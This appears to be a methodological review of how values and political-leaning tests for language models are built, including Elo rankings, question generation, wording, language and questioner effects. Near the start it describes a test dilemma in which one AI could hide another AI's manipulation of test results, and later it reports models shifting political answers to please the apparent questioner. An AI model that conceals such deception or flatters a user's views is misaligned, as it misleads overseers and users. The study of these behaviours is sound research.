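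In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating test results while developing new medical treatments. Exposing the manipulation would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model under test must choose one of two actions, hiding the deception in its report or disclosing it.

Claude also listed the values that support each action and sorted them into the 16 classes. If truthfulness supports disclosure and care supports hiding the deception, a model that discloses it gives truthfulness a win over care. After thousands of such contests, each value gets an Elo rating, a measure that chess players use to compare their strength. Under the usual formula, a value that wins a proportion *p* of its contests against another is ahead of it by

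*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The mix of dilemmas can change which value a model appears to favour. Suppose a model chooses truthfulness over care in 80 per cent of workplace dilemmas and 30 per cent of family dilemmas. If three quarters of the dilemmas are about the workplace and the rest are about family, it chooses truthfulness 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5 per cent of the time. If the proportions are reversed, it chooses truthfulness 42.5 per cent of the time.

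| Share of workplace dilemmas | Truthfulness wins | Elo lead over care |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 241 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 127 |
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 25% | 42.5% | −53 |
| 0% | 30% | −147 |

The model makes the same choices in every row. Truthfulness ranks above care whenever workplace dilemmas make up more than 40 per cent of the set, and below it otherwise. Elo ratings can adjust for some values facing stronger opponents than others, but they assign each value a single strength across all dilemmas, which is wrong in this example.

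How much this happens depends on how much a model's priorities vary between settings. Chiu and colleagues compared each model's rankings from the five most common settings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the result was 0.76 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.69 for GPT-4o. Changing the mix of workplaces, hospitals and schools would therefore probably leave most of the ranking intact, though it could reorder values that are close together.

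A different division of the dilemmas matters much more. When Chiu and colleagues separated the values by whether a human or another AI was affected, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher for humans on average, and communication 6.3 places lower. These are large moves in a list of 16. All the flagship models ranked privacy first or second overall, but a set with more dilemmas about the interests of AI systems might well have put it lower. (It is hard to say what privacy means for an AI system, so part of the shift may come from the labels.)

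A value's rank can also depend on which other values support the same action. In one published dilemma, care and protection support playing down a risk, while protection, professionalism and truthfulness support reporting it. If a model reports the risk out of professionalism, its choice also counts as a win for truthfulness. Human raters who checked 150 dilemmas mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions (an average rating of 4.25 out of 5), but their ratings can't show which value led a model to its choice.

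When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the bare names of two values, both models ranked privacy 14th. In the dilemmas, both ranked it first. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models' statements about their values don't predict their choices. That may be right, but the two rankings come from different questions. The dilemmas present privacy in situations involving AI risk rather than as an abstract word, and they also determine what a model must give up to protect it.

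There is some evidence that the rankings carry over to other questions. Across 28 models, those that rated privacy higher tended to do better on HarmBench, a test of whether models go along with harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.51). Those that rated care higher tended to do worse (−0.48). The correlations are moderate, and many of the models come from the same few families, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 28 unrelated models. It also supports only the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks care among its top three values and GPT-4.1 ranks it tenth, but these ranks don't show how often the two would act differently in ordinary use.

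A forced choice may also produce a ranking where a model has no firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave models the same kind of dilemma but let them answer that it depends, and some models chose a neutral option almost every time.

### Questions generated to separate models

LitmusValues uses dilemmas that set one value against another. Other tests search for questions that models answer differently, and the clearest example is *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025). *AdAEM* argues that older tests ask questions so generic that models give the same safe answers, so the scores show almost nothing about how models differ.

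AdAEM begins with 1,535 general questions on social issues. Several models answer a question, and a classifier estimates which of ten basic values each answer expresses, such as security, tradition or hedonism. (The ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values.) The program then scores the question by how far the models' values are from their average:

informativeness = Σ *α*ᵢ × KL(*p*ᵢ ‖ *p*_M)

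Here *p*ᵢ is the distribution of values in model *i*'s answers, *p*_M is the average of these distributions over all the models, with weights *α*ᵢ, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The score is zero if every model expresses the same values. A second term rewards questions whose wording expresses different values from the answers, so that models don't merely echo the question. The program rewrites promising questions, keeps those that score well and repeats the process. Duan and colleagues obtained 12,310 questions this way, including ones on recent events such as the war in Gaza.

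They then compared four models on AdAEM and three older tests. On one, a standard questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, the models had nearly identical profiles and valued power and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone) about equally, although the theory treats these two values as opposed. On another older test, scores differed between values but hardly at all between models. AdAEM produced clearly different profiles for each model.

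Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast in *Value Compass Benchmarks*. Value Compass is an online platform that scores 33 models on 27 value dimensions, using questions it generates for much the same purpose. o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same scores on a fixed set of questions but differed visibly on the generated ones. For example, on a question comparing experiential learning with traditional teaching, o3-mini's answer favoured creativity and experience, while DeepSeek-R1's favoured structure and predictability.

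This is a reasonable case for such questions. If four models score near the top of a scale, the test can't distinguish them even if they would advise a school differently. The old questionnaire's result on power and universalism is also suspicious, because a model that tends to agree with everything would produce that pattern.

The argument is weaker where it treats similarity as a sign of failure. Duan and colleagues call it counterintuitive that a Chinese and an American model should value hedonism equally, and Yao and colleagues make a similar point about DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini. But developers train on overlapping text and often aim for similar behaviour, so their models may be alike on most questions, and a test designed to find differences can't show whether they are.

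AdAEM also had an advantage in the comparison with older tests. At least three of the four models compared (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4) were among the nine that Duan and colleagues had used to build the questions. The program had searched for questions on which these models diverge, so their divergence was to be expected. A fairer comparison would use only models that weren't used in the search.

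The checks on AdAEM's validity are more persuasive. When Duan and colleagues instructed o3-mini, which wasn't one of the nine models, to favour a particular value, its score for that value rose by 31 per cent and its scores for opposing values fell by 58 per cent. So the test responds to a real change in behaviour. They also split the questions randomly into five parts, and the results agreed well. This shows that there are enough questions, but it can't reveal a bias in how the program finds them.

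The scoring makes the size of differences still harder to interpret, because AdAEM's final scores are win rates against other models. A model that expresses a value only slightly more often than every other model, but does so reliably, can have a win rate close to 100. On tradition, o3-mini scored 98.8 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.06, which does not show that o3-mini cares about tradition twice as much.

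The scores also depend on the topics. GLM-4 gave security a low priority on questions about technology and innovation but a high one on questions about philosophy and beliefs. Duan and colleagues count this as a strength, since AdAEM detects how values shift with context. But the overall profile therefore depends on how many questions the search produced on each topic. The models that generate the questions affect this mix. The questions Mistral Large generated, for instance, didn't mention Australia.

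For Value Compass, Yao and colleagues want to generate new questions whenever developers release or update models, to keep the test informative. A model's score could then change because a competitor's release changed the questions, much as a senator's rating can change when an interest group picks new votes.

### Questions chosen on other grounds

A test writer can ask for evidence that a question measures the intended value, whether or not models disagree about it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Value Portrait*. They selected 104 real messages, some from conversations with chatbots and others from Reddit and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each, for a total of 520 items.

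About 46 people rated each reply by how similar it was to their own thoughts and filled in an established questionnaire about their values. If people who value tradition more also tend to identify with a reply, that reply can serve as an item about tradition. Han and colleagues kept a reply as an item for a value if the correlation between its ratings and people's scores for that value was at least 0.3. They then asked 44 models to rate the same replies.

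Most of the models had similar profiles, scoring high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. This is consistent with AdAEM, because models can respond alike to everyday requests for advice and still differ on questions that a program selected to divide them.

Value Portrait also has selection problems. Han and colleagues kept only messages that could bring out a variety of values, so even these aren't a random sample of what users ask. Some items were probably also included by chance. Comparing 520 items with ten values gave 5,200 correlations, of which 549 passed the threshold of 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters per item, roughly 4 per cent of unrelated pairs, or around 200, would pass by chance.

 

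*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) controls the mix of questions instead. Its items cover all 224 combinations of seven themes (such as family and work), four roles for the model and eight aspects of cultural values. Each item describes a situation with two legitimate courses of action, one of which is more secular or more "emancipative" (favouring individual choice and equality over obedience). A model's score is the share of its answers that favour that option.

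Because the design is balanced, a researcher can see how much each theme affects the score. Across 20 models, the average was 0.756 on family items and 0.578 on work items. A test with three quarters family items and one quarter work items would average 0.71, and the reverse mix would average 0.62. The model's role mattered even more, with an average of 0.797 when judging someone else's behaviour and 0.573 when acting as an agent.

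The order of the models was more stable than their scores, especially at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. Among the models in the middle, T-Lite moved from 19th to 4th between roles on the emancipative scale, and gpt-oss-120b moved from 4th to 18th on the secular one. The average correlation between rankings from different themes was 0.59 on the emancipative scale and 0.41 on the secular one. Didenko and colleagues estimate that, with so few items per theme, even perfectly stable models would produce correlations of only about 0.69 and 0.44.

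The order of the answer options is a reason for some caution about this stability. The emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 items where an automated check could identify it, and the main experiment never reversed the order. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore rank high in every theme and role, whatever its values.

GYROval's balance doesn't make it representative either. Each theme gets one seventh of the items, and there is no reason to think users' questions are divided this way. But anyone interested in a different mix of themes can calculate the result from the theme scores.

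### When the ranking is fair but the gaps are too large

Selecting questions on which models disagree doesn't always change their ranking. Suppose Models C and D answer *N* questions. On *a* of them only Model C gives the secular answer, and on *b* of them only Model D does. The gap between their scores is (*a* − *b*) / *N*. If the test writer deletes every question on which the models agree, the gap grows to (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), but the same model is ahead. With more than two models, deleting the questions that all of them answer alike enlarges every gap by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

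In GYROval's data, keeping only the questions that divide models would roughly double the gap between two of them. A side experiment tested four small models, whose answers differed on 106 of the 225 items in the released file, which includes one duplicate. Averaged over the two scales, Google's Gemma 2 9B chose the secular or emancipative option about 78 per cent of the time and A-vibe, a Russian model, about 62 per cent. Removing the items on which all four models gave the same answers would widen that gap from 17 points to 35.

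A test made of questions that divide models ranks them fairly if it starts from a pool that resembles the target population of questions and drops only those that all the models answer alike. It also ranks them fairly, within the limits of chance, if the models come out in the same order on every topic, because the mix of topics then doesn't matter. In both cases, the gaps between their scores describe only the selected questions and exaggerate how much the models differ overall.

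A test that keeps only some of the disagreements can also rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose models C and D disagree on 70 of 1,000 questions, with C giving the more secular answer on 40 about family and D on 30 about work. C is ahead by 1 percentage point on the full set and by 14 points on the 70 disagreements. If the test includes only 20 of the family questions and all 30 of the work questions, D is ahead by 20 points. AdAEM is vulnerable to this problem because its program generates questions without reference to a target population, and its scores change with the topic. Its results are good evidence that models differ on contested issues, but weaker evidence about which model values security more in general.

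Choosing questions by how much models disagree can also hide a model that often differs from all the others. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, scored twelve models' answers from 0 to 6 by how strongly they favoured a value, and counted a scenario as high in disagreement if the standard deviation was at least 1.5. Two equal groups of models meet this threshold if their scores are 3 points apart, but a single model that disagrees with eleven identical ones must be 6 points away, the whole range of the scale.

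Random variation causes a milder problem. If two models answer yes-or-no questions at random, they will disagree on about half of them. If a test writer keeps only the questions on which they disagreed and asks them again, the models will disagree on only about half of those. Scoring the models on these new answers, rather than the ones used to select the questions, avoids exaggerating how much they disagree.

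Choosing scenarios where models disagree suited the purpose of Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to find weaknesses in the written rules that developers set for their models. They generated more than 300,000 conflicts between values and looked for ones where models diverged, on the theory that unclear rules lead to inconsistent behaviour. In 1.1 per cent of a random sample of the scenarios, all five OpenAI models either broke OpenAI's rules or gave answers that the judges called ambiguous. Where those five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1 per cent, so the selection made problems nearly five times as easy to find. But the selected scenarios would greatly understate how often the models follow the rules, because all five passed in only 18 per cent of them, compared with 76 per cent of the random ones.

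## How wording and the presumed questioner change answers

A test writer who has settled on a good mix of issues still has to put each one into words, in some language and in the voice of some questioner. Any of these choices can move a model's score while the issue stays the same. It helps to separate four kinds of change:

- A paraphrase says the same thing in other words.
- A loaded term or premise favours one side, as "illegal immigrants" does compared with "undocumented migrants".
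- A translation changes the language.
- A cue about the questioner, such as "I am a Republican", changes who seems to be asking and leaves the question alone.

A respondent with firm views should give the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. It is less clear that the answer should stay the same when the question adds a premise, such as crowded hospitals, because the premise gives the respondent something new to consider.

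### What sways people and what sways models

Wording affects people's answers too, in ways survey researchers have long catalogued. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues tested whether models react in the same ways. They used questions from Pew surveys to make 2,578 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. Some alterations usually sway people, such as reversing the order of the options or turning a question into a statement to agree with. Others, such as typos and scrambled letters, usually don't. Nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2, answered each version 50 times.

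No model followed the human pattern on all five biases tested, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. The chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to changes that sway people, but more to misspellings. People are harder to sway when they feel sure of their answer, but the models didn't show this pattern.

One of the five comparisons is hard to interpret. In one example, the original question asks whether voting is a privilege the state can limit, and the altered one asks whether it is a right nobody should forbid. Tjuatja and colleagues treat "no" to the original as equivalent to "yes" to the altered one. A model that says yes to everything would therefore appear to shift strongly in the opposite direction from people, even if the wording had no effect on it. All three base versions of Llama 2 did shift in that direction.

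These models are long out of date, but the comparison with people is still useful. People have opinions even though wording affects their answers, so some sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out a model having opinions. Sensitivity to typos is much harder to reconcile with having opinions.

### Paraphrase

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* tested four small open models with ten prompt openings, leaving the propositions unchanged. The opening significantly affected the economic score of all four models, but the social score of only one, Gemma. On 8 Values, a similar questionnaire with four axes, the opening mattered in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and axis. Technical settings such as temperature mostly made little difference.

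In the same paper, the models were trained further on eight collections of text. Scores changed about as often after training on neutral text, such as film reviews and mathematics problems, as after training on political text. This suggests that these small models' scores reflect much besides political views.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave three political questionnaires to seven larger models, with ten openings from the same source. On the five axes they report, the model accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variance in scores and the opening for less than 2 per cent. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the figures were 96.9 and 0.5 per cent, which means that changing the opening typically shifted scores about 7 per cent as much as changing the model did (the ratio of the square roots).

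These results are compatible because a significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, while a share of variance measures its size relative to other effects. The factor analysis also tested each model separately, so it didn't include differences between models. Small models may also be more sensitive to the opening than large ones.

Sakhawat and colleagues' figure also covers only a narrow kind of rewording. Their openings were all neutral requests for an opinion, set inside a long block of fixed instructions. They deliberately kept the propositions unchanged, reasoning that a reworded questionnaire needs fresh evidence that it still measures the same thing. That is a sound rule for administering a standard test, but it means the experiment can't show how much the wording of the propositions matters.

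Levy Yeyati and colleagues did reword the propositions, by machine-translating them into German and back, which changed 53 of the 62 English items. Four of the five models then scored between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right on the economic axis. With the original wording, the scores of all five had spanned only 1.41 points, so a paraphrase can move a model about as far as the gap between the leftmost and rightmost models. Some of the shift could have other causes, since the two versions ran in separate sessions and translation can change meaning as well as wording. Still, the shift is far larger than one would expect from the effect of openings in Sakhawat and colleagues' data.

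### Loaded terms and premises

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of loaded language on ten models, using ten contentious topics from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. For the terminology experiment, they wrote pairs of questions that differed only in which side's preferred terms they used. The models either answered on a five-point scale or wrote replies that judge models scored on that scale.

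The models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

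Some reversals would have happened anyway. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same multiple-choice terminology questions five times, Qwen 3.6 contradicted itself in 10.9 per cent of cases. But random contradictions have no political direction, so they can't explain the average shift of 0.74 points.

The premise experiment produced a larger difference, 1.14 points, but its meaning is less clear. The two versions contained different claims about an issue, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. In the multiple-choice format, the model rated its agreement with each statement, and the researchers reversed the scores for statements on one side. As in Meyer and colleagues' personality questionnaires, a tendency to agree with everything then raises the score on one side's statements and lowers it on the other's. A model that agrees half a point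 too readily would therefore show a one-point premise effect even if it didn't adapt to anyone's politics. A respondent could also sensibly agree that immigration both strains services and helps growth. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that this contrast isn't a pure change of stance. The terminology experiment avoids this problem because both versions contain the same question, so a tendency to agree affects them equally.

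A question that the researcher intended to be neutral can also contain a premise. Many tests use templates such as "What is your opinion on X?", with X replaced by a phrase naming the issue. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic*, compared 2,700 prompts of this kind with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in the style of real users' messages. Both sets covered the same tasks, user stances and six topics. Judge models rated GPT-5.4 mini's replies from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

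When prompts were meant to be neutral, replies averaged 0.48 points from neutral with templates and 0.07 with generated prompts. Two topics, climate change and the war in Ukraine, accounted for 85 per cent of the gap between the methods. The gap therefore averaged about one point on those two topics and a tenth of a point on the other four. The templates' wording is a likely cause. One referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", and another to climate change "and the appropriate policy response", which assumes that climate change requires a policy response.

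Chalkidis concludes that templates overstate a model's leaning. The experiment shows that the method of writing prompts affects the measured leaning, but it doesn't settle which method is more accurate. Human raters found the generated prompts about as realistic as real ones, and the templates less so. But Chalkidis had too few real prompts to measure the model's stance on them. A program told to write even-handed questions may also produce ones that lead to even-handed replies, while plenty of real users presumably do write "the Russian invasion".

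### Language

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass to five models. The economic scores were as follows:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

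Every economic score was left of centre, and 14 of the 15 social scores were on the libertarian side, with GPT-3.5 in French the only exception. The order of the models was much less stable. Of the ten possible pairs of the five models, four or five switched order between English and another language, depending on the language and axis. All four economic reversals between English and Spanish came from Mistral Large, which moved from furthest right to furthest left. Other reversals involved models with scores so close that repeating the same test could have changed their order.

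A shift in answers between languages could come from the model or from the translation. If the Spanish version of a proposition is milder than the English, a respondent with the same views in both languages will answer differently. To check this, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used a program to produce new Spanish and French translations. Of the 13 shifts that had seemed robust to the choice of items, 12 kept their direction and remained robust, so the official translations can't be the whole explanation.

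GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference vanished when Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded both versions of the questionnaire. After the rewording, four of the five models scored further left in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had shown a robust shift in that direction before. Much of the change probably came from the English side, since rewording had moved the English economic scores to the right. The researchers therefore warn that nobody can fully separate the effect of a language from the effect of a particular questionnaire in that language. Adding translations doesn't solve this problem, because each new translation is also a new wording.

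In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages instead of answering a fixed questionnaire, which produced about 74,000 passages. In each language, each model argued for both sides of every topic and also wrote about it neutrally. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the same model's arguments for the two sides.

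The language affected this neutral point on every topic and in every model, though it explained 12.6 per cent of the variance for Solar Pro 3 and only 5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The effect of a language depended almost entirely on the topic, so a researcher can't correct for it by, for example, subtracting a fixed amount from every Greek score. The models shared much of the pattern across languages and topics, and the average pattern of ten models had a correlation of 0.61 with that of the eleventh. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may come from the translations, since all the models received the same translated phrases and an odd one would have affected them all.

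Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, gave six models 239 statements from voting advice sites in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. They had started with 15 models and kept only those that passed robustness checks, which may partly explain why other studies found larger differences. A model that answers consistently within one language may well do so across languages too.

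### Who seems to be asking

An interviewer's apparent identity can influence how people answer a survey. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether the same is true of AI models. They used the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided the parties, all 62 Political Compass propositions, and 25 items from another Pew quiz. Six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered each item under six conditions that differed only in an opening line about the questioner. Including an initial round without these opening lines, the experiment produced 30,990 responses.

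| Questioner | Survey questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" | 85–93% |
| No opening line | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no opening line |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" | 14–43% |

The conservative opening reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive opening raised it by only 10 to 17. After the conservative opening, all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 to 2, GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of centre.

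These effects aren't random noise. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the survey part of the experiment several times, including once with randomness switched off, and the conservative opening had by far the larger effect every time.

The opening line may work partly as an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a clumsy request to answer as a conservative would, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably happens to some extent. This reading is less plausible in two other conditions, where the questioner claimed to be a researcher at a think tank, either the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. The pattern there was the same but weaker, so models do seem to react to who is asking, though perhaps less than the headline figures suggest.

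Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave newer models short user biographies and found similar behaviour. Answers to a liberal and a conservative user differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the five-point scale, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect once the biography stated an ideology.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that statements such as "I am a Republican" changed models' answers only by amounts consistent with the small fluctuations that occur anyway. However, the study measured how similar the answers were as texts. Two replies to a question about taxes can share most of their words and still support opposite policies, so this measure could easily miss a change of stance.

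### Whether models presume a liberal questioner

Törnberg and Schimmel go further and argue that the usual left-leaning result is partly due to sycophancy, because models respond as if a test's anonymous author wants a liberal answer. On this account, a progressive opening changes the answers little because it confirms what the model already assumed, while a conservative opening changes them more because it contradicts that assumption.

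A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry. Suppose a model leans left no matter who is asking, and defers somewhat to any user who states a political identity. If it already gives the more Democratic answer to three quarters of the questions, it can move left only on the remaining quarter.

The published ranges allow a rough test. Taking their midpoints, the share closer to Democrats was 73.5 per cent by default, 89 with the progressive opening and 28.5 with the conservative one. The progressive opening thus covered 15.5 of the 26.5 points available, or 58 per cent. The conservative opening covered 45 of the 73.5 points available, or 61 per cent. Relative to the room for movement, the two effects are almost equal. (Odds give a less even result. The progressive opening multiplied the odds of a more Democratic answer by about 3, and the conservative one divided them by about 7.)

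Törnberg and Schimmel's main figure for the asymmetry is larger. They calculate that the conservative opening had 8 times the effect of the progressive one, measured by the distance between a model's answers and each party's. But this measure also has a limit. If 80 per cent of Democrats say yes to a question, a model that always answers "yes" is 0.2 away from them and can't get any closer, whereas switching to "no" moves it to 0.8. The ratio is also fragile because it divides by the progressive opening's effect, which is near zero. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive opening brought the models no closer to Democrats.

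Models that leaned further left by default moved further right with the conservative opening (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left with the progressive one (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel note that a ceiling on how far left a model can score would produce both correlations, and they use the correlations to reject the idea that training has made models resist conservative users. They then treat the same correlations as a sign that the models are accommodating the questioner instead of expressing an ideology. This doesn't follow, because a model with a real left-wing disposition that defers to its users would produce them too. With six models, the correlation of 0.80 also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* is about 0.06).

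For more direct evidence, Törnberg and Schimmel asked each model 30 very divisive questions and had it say which answer the questioner wanted to hear before giving its own. With no opening line, the models named the answer Democrats prefer 75 per cent of the time and the one Republicans prefer 11 per cent of the time. They named the Democratic answer 87 per cent of the time with the progressive opening line and 19 per cent with the conservative one.

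This is consistent with their theory, but there is another possible explanation. By default, the models give the more Democratic answer to most questions of this kind, and a model might simply report the answer it considers right as the one a reasonable person wants. In another check, 94 per cent of the models' descriptions of the default questioner mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar. This person's average rating was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is close to the midpoint and gives little sign that the models presumed a liberal questioner.

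The most informative check replaced the anonymous questioner with an ordinary American, a student doing homework or a retiree. If the models' default left lean came from tailoring answers to a liberal academic, a retiree should have made a substantial difference. The ordinary American and the retiree moved answers away from Democrats by about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative on the same questions, and the student made almost no difference. The simpler explanation is that most of the default lean doesn't depend on the presumed questioner, though it's possible that models also tailor liberal answers to retirees. The experiment is strong evidence that a conservative user can get very different answers, but it only weakly supports any explanation of why an anonymous user gets liberal ones.

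### Why estimates of the effect differ so much

Several studies divide the variation in scores between the model and the circumstances of the question, and they reach wildly different results.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Share due to it | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakhawat and colleagues | Ten neutral openings | Under 2% | 90–98% |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 16 languages | 62% | 12% |
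| *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) | Political framing in the system prompt | 88–93% | 1–3% |

A system prompt is a set of instructions given before the conversation. The figures for languages are shares of the systematic variation only, which excludes differences between prompts on the same topic in the same language.

The share of variance attributed to the model or to wording depends on which models the researcher compares. Suppose scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, and rewording adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then accounts for 4 / (4 + 0.25), or 94 per cent, of the variance. If another researcher tests only similar models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model's share falls to 50 per cent, even though rewording affects scores by the same amount.

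Sakhawat and colleagues compared mild openings across seven models, six on the economic left and one on the right. Both the mild openings and the mix of models raise the share of variance attributed to the model. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* used framings designed to span the political spectrum, and acknowledges that this design partly explains the framings' large share of the variance. The shift in points is therefore more useful than the percentage of variance for judging whether wording matters in a particular test.

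Studies that count changed answers fall in between. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) questioned nine models on 24 issues using several prompting methods, including paraphrases and other languages. The model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55 per cent). Aldahoul and colleagues found more stability when they varied the role in their survey prompt. Asking the model to answer as an AI system disrupted answers the most, and several models then refused to take sides. Among those that still answered most questions, average agreement with the original answers remained above 0.6, on the scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

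### When rankings hold but levels move

A change of wording can shift every model's score and leave their order intact. Write the score of model *m* with wording *w* as

*y*(*m*, *w*) = *θ*(*m*) + *λ*(*w*) + *γ*(*m*, *w*)

Here *θ* is the model's average position, *λ* is the shift that a wording causes in all models, and *γ* is the additional shift it causes in this model. *λ* cancels when a researcher subtracts one model's score from another's, so only *γ* can change the models' ranking. For example, if models at −5, −4 and −3 all move right by 1.5 points, their ranking stays the same, but each one scores less far left.

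A high correlation between answers to two wordings can hide a shift of all the answers in one direction, because it shows only whether the same items still get the higher and lower answers. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' English test, the models' answers to the original and reworded propositions correlated at 0.92, yet the economic scores of four models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

Mild openings seem to produce little of either kind of change, at least in large models. Changing the language or the questioner often produces both. For example, whether DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o is more left-wing depends on who is asking. In Törnberg and Schimmel's data, DeepSeek-R1 was 0.14 points to the left of GPT-4o on the Political Compass by default and 1.23 points to its right when a conservative was asking.

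### What averaging over wordings repairs

The usual remedy for sensitivity to wording is to ask each question in several ways and average the answers. This works well when accidents of phrasing push answers in different directions. As with adding items to a test, averaging over *k* independent wordings divides the random part of the error variance by *k*.

A reliable estimate can require many differently worded prompts. In Amayuelas and colleagues' experiment, 88 per cent of the variance came from differences between prompts within the same model, language and topic, and the other 12 per cent was systematic. Averaging ten prompts reduces the 88 to 8.8, so only about 58 per cent of the variance between averages is systematic. The 88 per cent overstates the effect of wording alone, because the prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of a topic, such as climate change mitigation,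 and the measurement of each passage was noisy.

Averaging over wordings can't remove a bias that they all share. Chalkidis used 50 templates for each task, but they all named the issue with the same phrase, so a loaded phrase affected the average as much as it affected any one prompt. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 11 paraphrased prompts for each statement and still found significant differences between languages. As Chen and colleagues argue, using thousands of parliamentary motions, each in its own words, reduces the influence of any single phrasing, but the motions still share a style, since nearly all of them are phrased as demands that a government do something.

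A researcher can try to balance loaded terms by using each side's vocabulary equally often. This cancels their effect only if the two vocabularies pull equally hard. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments, wording that favoured the side liberal users tend to take moved answers by 0.74 points from the neutral survey questions, and wording that favoured the other side moved them by 0.23 points in the opposite direction. The average of the two is still about a quarter of a point from the neutral result. (The comparison is imperfect, because the survey questions weren't simply neutral versions of the loaded ones.)

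An average over questioners or languages may be accurate and still not match the answers any user gets. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, the model was closer to Democrats on 89 per cent of questions in the progressive condition and 28.5 per cent in the conservative one, which average to about 59 per cent. An average over languages also depends on the weight given to each. GPT-3.5's economic score is −3.35 if English, Spanish and French are weighted equally, and −4.96 if English has 80 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each. A researcher couldn't determine which figure to report by adding more paraphrases within each language.

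## What happens when a model must pick an answer

The answers a test permits can make its score misleading, even if its questions cover a fair mix of topics in neutral language. Most values tests for AI models use forced choice, so the results don't show indifference, qualifications or refusals. They also don't show how strongly the model favours the option it picked.

### Ties and missing levels

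Suppose a model faces 100 pairs of policies, and in each pair policy A protects freedom and policy B protects security. The model prefers A in 14 pairs and B in 6, and is indifferent in the other 80. Because it has to choose, something irrelevant must settle those 80 ties, often the order of the options. If a fraction *f* of the ties goes to A, the model chooses A in 14 + 80*f* pairs.

| Treatment of the 80 ties | Score for A |
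|---|---|
| Ties go to the first option, and A is always first | 94% |
| Ties go to the first option, and A is first in half the pairs | 54% |
| The researcher drops the ties | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Ties go to the first option, and B is always first | 14% |

The model is the same in every row. The 70 per cent figure is correct for the pairs in which the model has a preference, but it doesn't show that there are only 20 such pairs. A model with firm preferences in all 100 pairs, 54 for A and 46 for B, could equally produce the 54 per cent figure.

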